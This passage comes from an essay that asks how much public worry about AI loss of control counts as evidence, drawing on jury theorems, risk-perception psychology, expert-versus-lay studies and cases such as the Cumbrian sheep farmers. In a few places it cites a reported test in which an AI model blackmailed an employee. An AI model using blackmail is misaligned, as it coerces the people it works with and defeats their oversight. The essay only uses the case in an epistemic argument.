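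Nobody has measured the correlation for public worry about AI, and the 0.2 is only an example. The formula is also meant for numerical estimates, which the fixed answers in a poll only roughly resemble. Still, the formula gives a sense of scale. If five independent people, each right 55% of the time, all thought AI dangerous, they would raise our person's belief from 5% to about 13%, far below 99.8%.

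The formula can give a poll too much weight because it assumes that people's errors average out to zero, and a bias that everyone shares does not. If a factory's bathroom scales all read two kilograms too heavy, averaging the readings from a thousand of them gives a precise answer that is still two kilograms too high. Similarly, if most people overestimate dangers they can picture vividly, or underestimate dangers that have never happened before, a larger sample measures that bias more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

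Dietrich and Spiekermann built this limit into their own jury theorem. In their version, the information that voters share helps them on some questions and misleads them on others. However large the group, the majority is right only as often as the shared information helps, plus half of the times it neither helps nor misleads. Suppose that what Americans hear about AI has a 60% chance of leading them to the right answer and a 40% chance of leading them to the wrong one, whether AI is dangerous or safe. A majority of the whole country would then be right 60% of the time. If that majority said AI was dangerous, the likelihood ratio would be 60/40, or 1.5, which would raise a 5% belief in the danger to 7.3%, however many people agreed.

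### Where the correlation comes from

Most people have never seen an AI system resist its operators, so they depend on what others tell them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and friends each pass on only some of the information they receive and add their own interpretation, so that concern can grow or shrink at every stage. Four features of the information matter most: how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises.

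Kasperson and colleagues' main example of growing concern is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. During the accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Concern can also shrink. When they wrote, the public took little interest in smoking, driving without seat belts or radon gas in homes, though specialists regarded all three as serious. So correlation can lead people to share a lack of concern as easily as a worry.

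Disputes between experts tend to increase concern, because they make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. If this holds for AI, the public quarrel that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic could have raised worry whichever side had the better arguments. Kasperson and colleagues also report that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard several times, especially from different sources. That is reasonable when the sources are independent, but someone who reads the same researcher's post on ten news sites and treats each report as separate evidence is counting one opinion ten times.

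An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which talk about a danger spreads belief in it, and belief leads to more talk. Each mention makes the danger more believable because people judge a danger more likely when examples come to mind easily. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking careless, which makes agreement seem wider than it is. A cascade can start from a real danger or an imaginary one, so its size is poor evidence that the danger is real.

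Kasperson and colleagues would object to calling any of this distortion, because they deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. They argue that the public's response is part of what determines the harm. This makes sense for Three Mile Island, where the reaction did far more harm than the radiation, but it is much less convincing for loss of control. Whether engineers can stop a particular AI system depends on the system and the engineers, and hardly at all on how worried poll respondents were.

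The evidence that news and fiction cause worry about AI is weaker than commentators suggest. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies of how news and fiction portray AI. One found more coverage and more negative headlines after the launch of ChatGPT. Another found that common British stories about AI often involve anxiety. But a 2017 study of three decades of New York Times articles found the coverage more positive than negative. These studies describe what people could have read or heard, but they don't show how much less worried the same people would be without those articles and stories.

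People's judgments can also be correlated without any contact or common source. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines a chicken whose sex is hard to tell. Millions of people judge it to be male from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time. One woman judges it to be female from its head movements, using an equally reliable method. If nobody misapplies either method, the chicken is as likely to be female as male. The millions count as one opinion, even if they all discovered the method separately. If Hanson is right, public worry about AI is like this, because everyone is reacting with the same instinctive fear of strange futures.

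### When worry adds nothing to its causes

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which you think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, and your friends Alex and Jessie pass them on imperfectly. Alex tells you that a storm is coming, which raises your probability to 68%. Jessie then tells you the same thing. Your probability should now rise to 82% if they heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

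Even if there is only one forecast, Jessie's report is some evidence, because it makes you more confident that the forecast predicted a storm. If you then read the forecast yourself, your probability becomes 80% and stays there however many more friends repeat the prediction. The forecast screens off your friends' reports, which means they add no evidence once you know what it predicts.

Much public worry about AI could be screened off in this way. If a million people become worried because they read Hubinger's estimate, their worry gives someone who has already read it no further evidence about the risk.

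People can also count the same evidence twice by updating on both an incident and the public's reaction to it. Suppose a company reports that one of its models blackmailed an employee in a test, and a poll the next month finds that worry has risen. If the public would have reacted the same way whether or not AI was going to escape control, the rise in worry has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who already knows about the incident, and adds nothing to the evidence from the incident itself. The poll would be useful to someone who had missed the news, since it would suggest that something had happened.

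This also makes it less important whether ChatGPT or the extinction warnings caused the 2023 jump in British worry. Anyone who already knows about both learns little from the jump either way.

The public adds something only if it has evidence or judgement that the known causes don't already contain. Specialists can learn from the public even when they have more evidence. *Consensus Gentium*, by the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), illustrates this with two people estimating the share of black marbles in an urn. One has seen ten draws, and the other has seen the next six. The first is better informed but should still move towards the second's estimate, because it rests on draws he did not see. If the six had been among the ten, he would have had nothing to learn from them. On loss of control, the evidence lay people have is mostly a small part of what specialists have already seen.

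In practice nobody can trace who influenced whom, and Pilditch and colleagues argue that more data alone wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a third friend, Danny, talks to Alex and Jessie, and you hear only from Danny. To use his report properly, you need to know how far he allowed for the possibility that Alex and Jessie had heard the same forecast. The usual Bayesian models need that as an input, although it is what you wanted to find out. Nearly everyone who answers a poll about AI is in Danny's position, so the effective number of opinions has to stay a rough judgement, even for someone who accepts all the mathematics.

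### Whether people who follow others add weight

Philosophers have long argued over a similar inference, that the number of people who believe in God is evidence that God exists. Meierding applied Bayes' theorem to this common consent argument and concluded that it is inductively valid. Kelly is more cautious, but thinks philosophers have dismissed it too quickly. In his view, widespread belief in a claim supports it when its truth is part of the best explanation of why people believe it.

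If ten people work out a hard sum separately and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct. If one person did the sum and the other nine copied, the copying explains their agreement whether or not 138 is correct, so the nine copied answers add no evidence.

John Stuart Mill went further and called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence" that should only send a thinker to look at their reasons. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes when they weigh reasons, so even if you have all the evidence other people have, their response to it is a check on yours. This is the best answer to the claim that public worry adds no evidence once the incidents are known. Specialists who read about the blackmail test and feel no concern might take the public's alarm as a sign that they themselves have grown too used to such reports. But the check is only as good as the judgement of the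 people who provide it, so it is worth more when ten mathematicians disagree with you about a sum than when ten strangers do.

Barnett responds to Jennifer Lackey's argument that even people who rely on others' opinions can add weight. Lackey distinguishes parrots, who would repeat anything, from people who consider whether a source is reliable and whether its claim fits what they already know. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he checked her working first, or had good reason to think she was good at logic, then on Lackey's view their agreement is better evidence than Beth's answer alone.

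Barnett agrees with this but not with her wider conclusion that the number of dependent believers matters in itself. His test is whether you could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If you knew beforehand that Chad would agree with Beth whatever she wrote, his agreement is no evidence. If he might have found a mistake and disagreed, his agreement is some evidence. If you already know that he has looked into Beth's record and trusts her, his good opinion of her is evidence, but his copying adds nothing to it.

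Suppose Beth is right five times in six, or 83% of the time. If Chad copies her blindly, their shared answer is still 83% likely to be right. If he catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, an answer they agree on is 91% likely to be right. If he works independently and is as accurate as Beth, an answer they agree on is 96% likely to be right.

So the dispute leaves open the factual question of whether people check the warnings they hear about AI. Some consider the source, such as the Politico respondents who took AI leaders' warnings for marketing. Considering the source helps people judge whether the speakers are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and few respondents could have checked the technical argument.

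After the warnings, concern rose among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. Nobody could have predicted every answer from the warnings alone, but that doesn't show that people were thinking for themselves. In an example from Barnett, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. The die makes Chad less predictable, but his answer still adds no evidence to Beth's, because the roll has nothing to do with logic. If party loyalty decides who accepts a warning about AI, the differences it produces likewise add no evidence about the risk.

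### Whether an origin in fiction discredits the worry

According to the argument from films, people fear AI because of *The Terminator* and similar stories, so their fear is no reason to think AI is dangerous. This is partly right. Screenwriters choose plots that hold an audience, and a machine that escapes control makes a better film than one that does its job, so they would have written these films whether or not AI was going to be dangerous. If a person's worry comes entirely from such films, its likelihood ratio is about 1.

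A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, so the person who started at 5% should stay there rather than drop to 1% because the idea has appeared in bad films. Hammer's claim of a "baseless moral panic" requires separate evidence that AI is safe. An explanation of where the public got its fear can't provide that evidence.

Even this limited use of the argument requires that films explain the worry. Kelly points out that a rival explanation can weaken the support a widespread belief gives before anyone has shown the explanation is correct. But a critic who relies on it has to defend it, because if it fails, the support returns. He adds that people who pick up a belief from a common source can later drop it, so if many keep it after thinking about it, that needs explaining too.

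The polls give some reason to doubt that films alone explain public concern about AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, yet few people in Britain named AI as a likely cause of human extinction in 2016. Alien invasions are also common in films, but far fewer Americans chose aliens than AI in YouGov's 2025 survey. Something other than films must explain most of that difference. It could be real progress in AI, or news coverage and warnings from specialists, which an informed reader already knows about.

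Fiction may even have made people less worried about AI. If Hanson is right that people dismiss strange futures as science fiction, films gave people both a picture of dangerous AI and a reason not to take it seriously, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

Someone who is unsure about the argument can average over both possibilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that films and similar influences would have made the public worry anyway, so that widespread worry had a 90% chance of arising whether AI was dangerous or safe. In the remaining 30%, the original 90% and 60% apply. Averaging gives a 90% chance of worry if AI is dangerous and 81% if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.11, which raises the 5% to about 5.5%.

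## What lay judgements of risk respond to

How much weight public worry about AI deserves depends mostly on the chance that people would worry even if AI were safe. Psychologists can't measure that chance directly, but since the 1970s they have studied why people fear some hazards and not others. A safe technology should seldom alarm people if they mostly fear whatever kills the most, but it should often alarm them if they react to features that safe and dangerous technologies share.

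### Thirty hazards and four groups of judges

In the psychometric method, people rate many hazards numerically, and researchers look for what the feared ones have in common. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) had four groups rate 30 activities and technologies. Three were lay groups, made up of members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (a community-service organisation for business and professional people). The fourth was a group of 15 experts.

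Participants put the 30 items in order of the risk of dying that each posed to American society as a whole. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest from there, so a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers urged them to compare their numbers and adjust them until they looked right. These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
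|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers then found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. Some were counts of known victims. Others, including the one for nuclear power, rested on inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. The experts' ratings followed the estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). For lay people the correlation was 0.62 in the League, 0.56 in the Active Club and 0.50 among students. Apparently the experts took "risk" to mean yearly deaths, while the lay groups also had something else in mind.

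To find out what lay judgements were responding to, the researchers asked all four groups to rate the hazards on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether the harm is delayed, whether the risk is new, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether it kills many people at once, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people dread it. The groups largely agreed on these ratings, even for hazards whose overall risk they disagreed about. For the League and the students, a formula combining dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years produced scores that had a correlation of 0.95 with their risk ratings. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

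Many of the qualities were correlated. For example, people who thought a risk was voluntary usually also thought it was controllable and well known. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which replaces a set of overlapping ratings with a few underlying scales. Two scales were enough, and people now usually call them dread and the unknown.

Later work rated a longer list of hazards on 18 qualities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) report in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that the dread scale then covered hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfairly distributed and threatening to future generations. The unknown scale covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. A third scale measured how many people were exposed. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the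 riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. A hazard's score on the unknown scale had little connection with how risky they thought it was.

People do not always judge risks along the same two scales. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that the nine qualities did not always group into dread and the unknown when researchers measured American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for both. The finding that dread correlates with perceived risk is more useful for judging worry about AI than the exact number of scales.

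### What people expected of a nuclear disaster

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all the undesirable qualities. Its opponents knew that it had killed few people so far, but it stood out for how bad they thought an accident could be.

The researchers had asked each person how many times deadlier a disastrous year would be than an average one, and multiplied the answer by the person's estimate of deaths in an average year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, had concluded that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would promptly kill 3,300 people. It estimated that, with 100 reactors, the odds against an accident of that size in the following year were about 2 million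 to 1.

So far, the official estimate of the size of a nuclear disaster has been more accurate than the public's. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months. United Nations agencies later estimated that its radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and estimates for the whole of Europe run to tens of thousands. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, radiation killed no one in the short term, though the strain of evacuation contributed to roughly 2,000 deaths. A respondent who expected 10,000 deaths, counting cancers over many decades, may have been about right, but an estimate of 100,000 deaths within the year was far too high.

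These accidents also showed that reactors could fail in ways engineers had thought very unlikely. Lay people who doubted that reactors were as well controlled as the industry said were therefore partly right, even if they greatly overestimated the deaths. The accidents don't refute the odds of 2 million to 1, because none has promptly killed 3,300 people, and the Soviet reactor had a different design from the American ones.

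### Wrong numbers or a richer idea of risk

Slovic and colleagues concluded that lay people have a "much richer" model of risk than most technical experts. Suppose a ski slope and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year. The skiers chose the danger and enjoy the skiing, while the plant's neighbours may have had no choice and get none of the profits. Someone who objects more to the plant has not made an arithmetical mistake. Nor has someone who would accept ten separate deaths more readily than an accident that wipes out a village of ten, or who minds harm to people not yet born.

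The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this gives the public too much credit. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's collected papers, he argues that people often fear the wrong things because they get the numbers wrong. In one experiment, people were told that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the toll from 40 other causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They ranked homicide above diabetes, though diabetes killed more. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. They also found that people exaggerate the toll from causes that are easy to remember.

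People were also far too sure of their judgements. In a follow-up, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 or more, about one answer in eight was wrong.

Sunstein also doubts that qualities such as dread explain the risk ratings. The researchers, not the participants, chose the qualities, and people who already feared a hazard may simply have rated it badly on all of them. Dread is so close to fear that it barely explains why people fear a hazard. Some rankings are hard to explain by any of the qualities. In one list of 90 hazards, smoking came ninth and marijuana 85th, though neither is obviously more voluntary than the other. People may just have thought, correctly or not, that smoking killed more.

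Howard Margolis, whose work Sunstein draws on, offers another explanation: people judge a hazard harshly when they see its dangers but not its benefits. New York parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks and disrupted parents' lives, many decided that the asbestos was not so dangerous. Slovic found a related effect. Telling people that a technology had large benefits made them think its risks were lower, and telling them that its risks were low made them think its benefits were larger. He called this the affect heuristic, meaning that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their general good or bad feeling about it.

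Sunstein proposes testing the dispute by asking people to estimate deaths directly and checking whether those estimates explain their fears. If they do, the fears are factual errors. The existing evidence goes partly against him, because lay people's risk ratings didn't closely follow even their own estimates of yearly deaths. But it doesn't fully support Slovic either. The belief that a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people is a factual claim, and calling it part of a richer idea of risk doesn't make it true. On nuclear power, lay people combined a reasonable concern about catastrophes with a poor estimate of how large one would be.

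Yearly deaths are a bad measure of rare but catastrophic hazards. A technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people on earth would cause an average of 8,000 deaths a year, but in nearly every year the count would be zero. A ranking by past deaths would therefore put it at the bottom, and would put loss of control of AI there too, until it happened. People who ask how bad the worst case could be are asking a better question than people who count past deaths, although they also need to know how likely that case is.

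The psychometric studies also found that lay people judge an accident more serious when they see it as a sign of worse ones to come, which they do mainly when the hazard is dreaded and poorly understood. This is often sensible, because a minor fault in a system nobody understands could reveal a great deal, while a train crash with a familiar cause teaches engineers little about future rail accidents. So it would be reasonable for people to react strongly to a test in which an AI model blackmailed someone, even though the test did no harm.

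### Culture and values

Neither account explains why people with the same information disagree so much. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people tend to see risks in ways that suit the groups they belong to. His theory places people on two scales, from individualist to communitarian and from hierarchical to egalitarian. Individualists dislike government interference, so they are slow to believe in dangers that would justify it. Egalitarians resent fixed inequalities of wealth and power, so they readily believe that powerful industries are dangerous. Each side then finds the evidence for its own position more convincing.

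In 2006 Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues used this theory to criticize Sunstein in a review of one of his later books. They argued that much of what he treated as error is really disagreement about what a good society looks like. If so, handing the decision to expert regulators would quietly settle a dispute over values, in which experts have no special authority. Sunstein replied that cultural differences result largely from the ordinary mental shortcuts. People in different groups hear different stories and trust different friends, so they make different mistakes. He agreed that governments should respond to citizens' values, but not to their factual errors.

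Whether Kahan won the debate makes little difference to someone who only wants to know if AI is dangerous. If an egalitarian fears AI because large companies own it, the fear reflects the egalitarian's view of large companies and would be about as strong whether or not engineers could stop the system. Kahan's argument matters much more for decisions about who should bear the risk, and with whose agreement.

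His theory has some support in attitudes to AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technical fields. The surveys ran in April and May 2021 and asked about AI in general and in six uses, including policing, medical diagnosis and weapons. Individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were all important in explaining people's attitudes. Expecting to benefit from AI made people more willing to see it used, but did not affect their support for governing it. The students supported the use of AI more than the public did, but did not support its regulation more.

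The statistical model assumes that values shape views of AI rather than the reverse. That is plausible for 2021, when few Americans had thought much about AI, but less certain now that AI is a political issue. Another limitation is that the questions were about using and regulating AI, and someone can favour AI in hospitals while fearing that a future system will escape control.

Demographic and other personal characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI in an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a website that tests ideas from psychology. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects, and no other characteristic had much effect. This doesn't contradict Kahan, since people of the same age and sex can hold opposite values. But cultural theory is about why people differ, so a worry that most Americans share needs some other explanation as well.

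### Why experts are not always better judges

*Rating the Risks* had only 15 experts, too few to prove that experts judge risk better, though readers often took the correlation of 0.92 between their ratings and death figures as proof. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, point out that no one could be an expert on mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear power all at once. The lay groups also did not know that the researchers would compare their ratings of "risk" with death figures, and they might have answered differently if they had.

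Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. Experts saw less risk than lay people in most of the studies, but Rowe and Wright thought social and demographic differences between the groups could explain this. In one exception, undergraduates' ratings of various countries' political risk were close to those of professional analysts.

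These studies offer little evidence that experts judge risk better than the public, but they don't show that experts are no better. Only the 1979 data allowed a comparison of both groups' judgements with real frequencies. The other studies show that the two groups disagree, but not which is right.

The reviewers then ran a fairer test with Fergus Bolger. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared life insurance underwriters, who assess how likely applicants are to die, with university students. Both groups estimated how likely people are to die of various conditions, and how likely someone who has a condition is to die of it. The chief underwriter said that the second kind of estimate captured the essence of the job. The researchers also asked both groups to compare pairs of conditions and say which killed more people,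 and how many times more.

The students and the underwriters both ranked the conditions well by danger, and both overestimated the chances of dying. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. When comparing pairs, the underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was than the other, although both groups underestimated the differences. The professionals therefore had only a small advantage on a task very close to their own work.

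Wright and colleagues blame the lack of feedback. A new underwriter learns by matching the judgements of senior colleagues, and a bad decision may not come to light until the customer dies, perhaps 20 years into a 25-year policy. Weather forecasters, by contrast, state a probability of rain, find out the next day whether it rained, and do it again hundreds of times a year. For some kinds of weather, US National Weather Service forecasters have beaten the available statistical methods.

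Seeing outcomes often does not make people's judgements accurate if they ignore the outcomes or influence them. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they judged how often certain hands occur no better than anyone else, apparently because they had no reason to keep track. A busy waiter might guess which customers will tip badly and give them worse service. If they then tip badly, perhaps because of the service, he becomes more confident in a skill he may not have. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

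Experts can be wrong even about technical matters when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

AI researchers can train a model, test it and learn within weeks whether a change improved it. They get no such feedback when they estimate the chance that people will permanently lose control of a future system, because that has never happened. And if a company holds back a model because it seems dangerous, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Experts can manage without feedback if they have a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they predict an eclipse, but nobody has such a theory of how advanced AI systems will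 behave.

Lay people, like experts, have no feedback on loss of control. The research is therefore a reason to give expert forecasts of this danger less weight, but not to give public worry more. Experts still know far more about how the systems work, which helps with many smaller questions even if it doesn't settle whether people will lose control. The accuracy of AI experts' forecasts so far is a separate matter from what this research predicts.

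Wright and colleagues recommend at least checking that a judgement is internally consistent when nobody can check it against outcomes. A consistent judgement can still be wrong, but the public's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are not even consistent, since they moved from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question changed.

### Where AI falls on these scales

Researchers have begun to apply the psychometric method to AI. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, some of them in information technology, to rate seven digital threats on dread and the unknown. The threats ranged from familiar ones such as phishing to newer ones that AI poses. The workers fell into four groups with different levels of dread, so reactions to such threats vary even within one country's workforce.

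Most research on how people perceive AI's risks concerns less dramatic dangers than loss of control. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers studies of AI built for particular tasks, mainly in health, consumer behaviour and finance. Familiarity, trust and privacy were among the main influences on how risky people considered these systems. A bank customer's doubts about an automated loan decision may have little to do with fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

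People's general feelings about technology also affect what they say about AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) groups respondents to a Pew survey by their views of AI and compares the groups' worries about driving safety. It builds on earlier evidence that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to find others threatening too. If someone fears nuclear power, pesticides and AI alike, their fear of AI is better evidence about them than about AI.

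A German survey found signs of the affect heuristic. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, people's overall opinion of various AI scenarios depended mainly on how beneficial they thought each one would be, and less on how risky. Together, perceived benefit and risk explained over 96% of the variation in opinion between scenarios, while perceived likelihood had no significant effect. People's overall opinion of AI is therefore a very poor guide to how likely they think a disaster is. However, regular users in YouGov's 2023 survey were more worried about extinction than other people, which suggests that a good feeling about AI isn't enough to remove the fear of it.

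We can predict without a poll that loss of control over AI would score high on the dread scale. It is uncontrollable by definition, and in the extreme case it is global, fatal, involuntary and the end of all future generations. It would also score high on the unknown scale, because it is new and scientists don't understand it well. If people rated it as they rated the 30 hazards in *Rating the Risks*, they would probably find it terrifying.

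The description of a terrifying event is the same whether the event has a one-in-two or a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, so people who react to the description would be frightened either way. That brings the likelihood ratio of their worry closer to 1. Slovic and colleagues unintentionally illustrated this in 1985, when they noted that recombinant DNA technology, which combines genes from different organisms, shared several of the features that made people fear nuclear power. They forecast that it could face similar opposition if it ever caught the public's attention. They could make that forecast from how people saw the technology, without knowing whether it was dangerous.

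Lay ratings of the 30 hazards had some value as a guide to danger, since they correlated with yearly deaths at 0.5 to 0.6. People had decades of news, accidents and personal experience from which to learn that cars kill more often than vaccinations do. They have no such record for AI escaping control, so they lack the evidence that helped their ratings track deaths.

People rightly dread nuclear war, although it has killed nobody since 1945. Counting yearly deaths would miss that danger entirely. But people also gave nuclear reactor accidents a very high dread score, and a reactor accident is nowhere near as destructive as a nuclear war. They were right to see both as hazards that could get out of hand and harm many people who had no say in them. Their dread was a much poorer guide to how many people each could kill, and it couldn't show how likely either was.

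The same is true of a danger that has not yet occurred. Public dread of AI is fair evidence that people see its worst case as catastrophic, beyond their control and imposed on them without their consent. Lay people and experts agreed closely when they rated such qualities for other hazards, so there is no reason to dismiss what the public says about them. By Price's rule, nobody should ignore a worst case of that kind unless it is extremely improbable. But finding out how improbable it is requires studying the systems and the people who run them, because the public would dread it whether or not it was likely.

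## Cases in which lay people corrected experts

People who live or work with something often know things about it that outside specialists don't, and this local knowledge has sometimes allowed them to correct experts. Sheep farmers, AIDS patients, parents in a Massachusetts town and people who ran British post offices were all right about something important that specialists or officials had denied or overlooked. Each group also made mistakes, which help to show when a lay view deserves weight.

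### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl explosion onto the hills of Britain. Scientists and political leaders immediately dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently predicted that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended it indefinitely. The sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) describes what happened next in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, drawing on interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England.

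The ban at first covered more than 4,000 British farms, about 500 of them in Cumbria. Within three months officials had reduced the Cumbrian area to 150 farms, but those were still restricted when Wynne published his study. The government lifted the last British restrictions only in 2012, 26 years after the forecast of three weeks.

The forecast was wrong because of the soil. Scientists had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it chemically so that plants can't absorb it. On such land, lambs would eat contaminated grass once and then recover. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which plant roots can still take up caesium, so new grass kept contaminating the lambs.

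Scientists, not the farmers, found this mistake over the next two years, when they looked for the reason contamination had stayed high. The dispute about the soil was among specialists. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and had warned the government at the time, but that its advisers took little notice of ecology.

The farmers' knowledge of sheep let them foresee a flaw in one of the scientists' experiments. The scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite and compared them with sheep on untreated land. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

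Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Farmers knew the valleys had very little grass and that the extra lambs would turn them into "a desert in days", as one put it. This would also damage the next year's breeding. Some farmers waited as advised, found that the contamination had not fallen, and lost their compensation because they had missed the deadline for selling. Hill farmers learn such things from older farmers and soon see the results when they misjudge how much grass they have.

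The farmers had a weaker case about where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactivity over much the same hills. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was a fingerprint of Chernobyl. The ratio was about two to one in Chernobyl's fresh fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material, because caesium-134 decays faster. But officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. Farmers were right to suspect that some of the contamination was older, though those who insisted that none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong.

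Many farmers rejected the fingerprint evidence because the same scientists had just been wrong twice, and because the authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire. Wynne considers this a rational way to judge a source. It was a good reason to trust the scientists less, but not evidence that Sellafield was to blame. Farmers also accused the scientists of not understanding the contamination and of having known all along how long it would last. Wynne admits these accusations contradict each other if taken literally, but thinks both expressed the farmers' sense that outsiders were threatening their way of life. That may explain why farmers believed both, but at least one was false.

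The farmers rarely voiced their doubts in public, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. Wynne thinks an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows". So a poll can miss local knowledge even when it reaches the people who have it.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the 1980s, most American researchers thought a trustworthy drug trial needed patients who were as similar as possible and took only the treatments under study. They often excluded people who were taking other medicines or had taken them in the past. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists got some of these rules changed.

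Many activists had AIDS or knew people who did, so they knew how patients behaved in trials. For many patients, a trial was the only way to get a drug that might save their lives. Some lied about their medical history to get in, and others secretly took forbidden medicines after joining. Rules meant to keep the data clean were therefore helping to corrupt it. Some trials also could not recruit enough people because the treatment they offered was so unattractive. Terry Sutton, who had an eye infection that could blind him, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for the best trial when it came.

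The activists had support from within medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the variety and confusion of ordinary medical practice. Activists argued for pragmatic trials and found allies among biostatisticians and community doctors. They also argued that trials should include more women, minorities and people who injected drugs, both because this would be fairer and because results from middle-class white men might not apply to everyone else. Researchers responded by widening the entry criteria, recruiting more varied patients and letting participants take other medicines.

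The activists won this dispute partly by argument and partly by pressure, without an experiment to settle it. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and again at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers also needed patients who would enrol and follow the rules. The activists were right that strict rules led patients to cheat or stay away, but it is less clear whether looser trials gave more accurate results. Some leading activists later moved back towards strict trials because they wanted firm evidence about which drugs worked.

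The activists' early hopes for particular drugs mostly failed. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) reports that in early 1985 people with AIDS discovered that pharmacies in Mexican border towns sold an antiviral drug, ribavirin, for two dollars a box. Couriers were soon smuggling it to patients across the United States, along with isoprinosine, which was supposed to strengthen the immune system. Neither drug proved effective against AIDS. Wealthier patients, including the actor Rock Hudson, went to Paris for a drug called HPA-23, which French doctors had to stop giving to some patients because it was toxic to the blood and liver.

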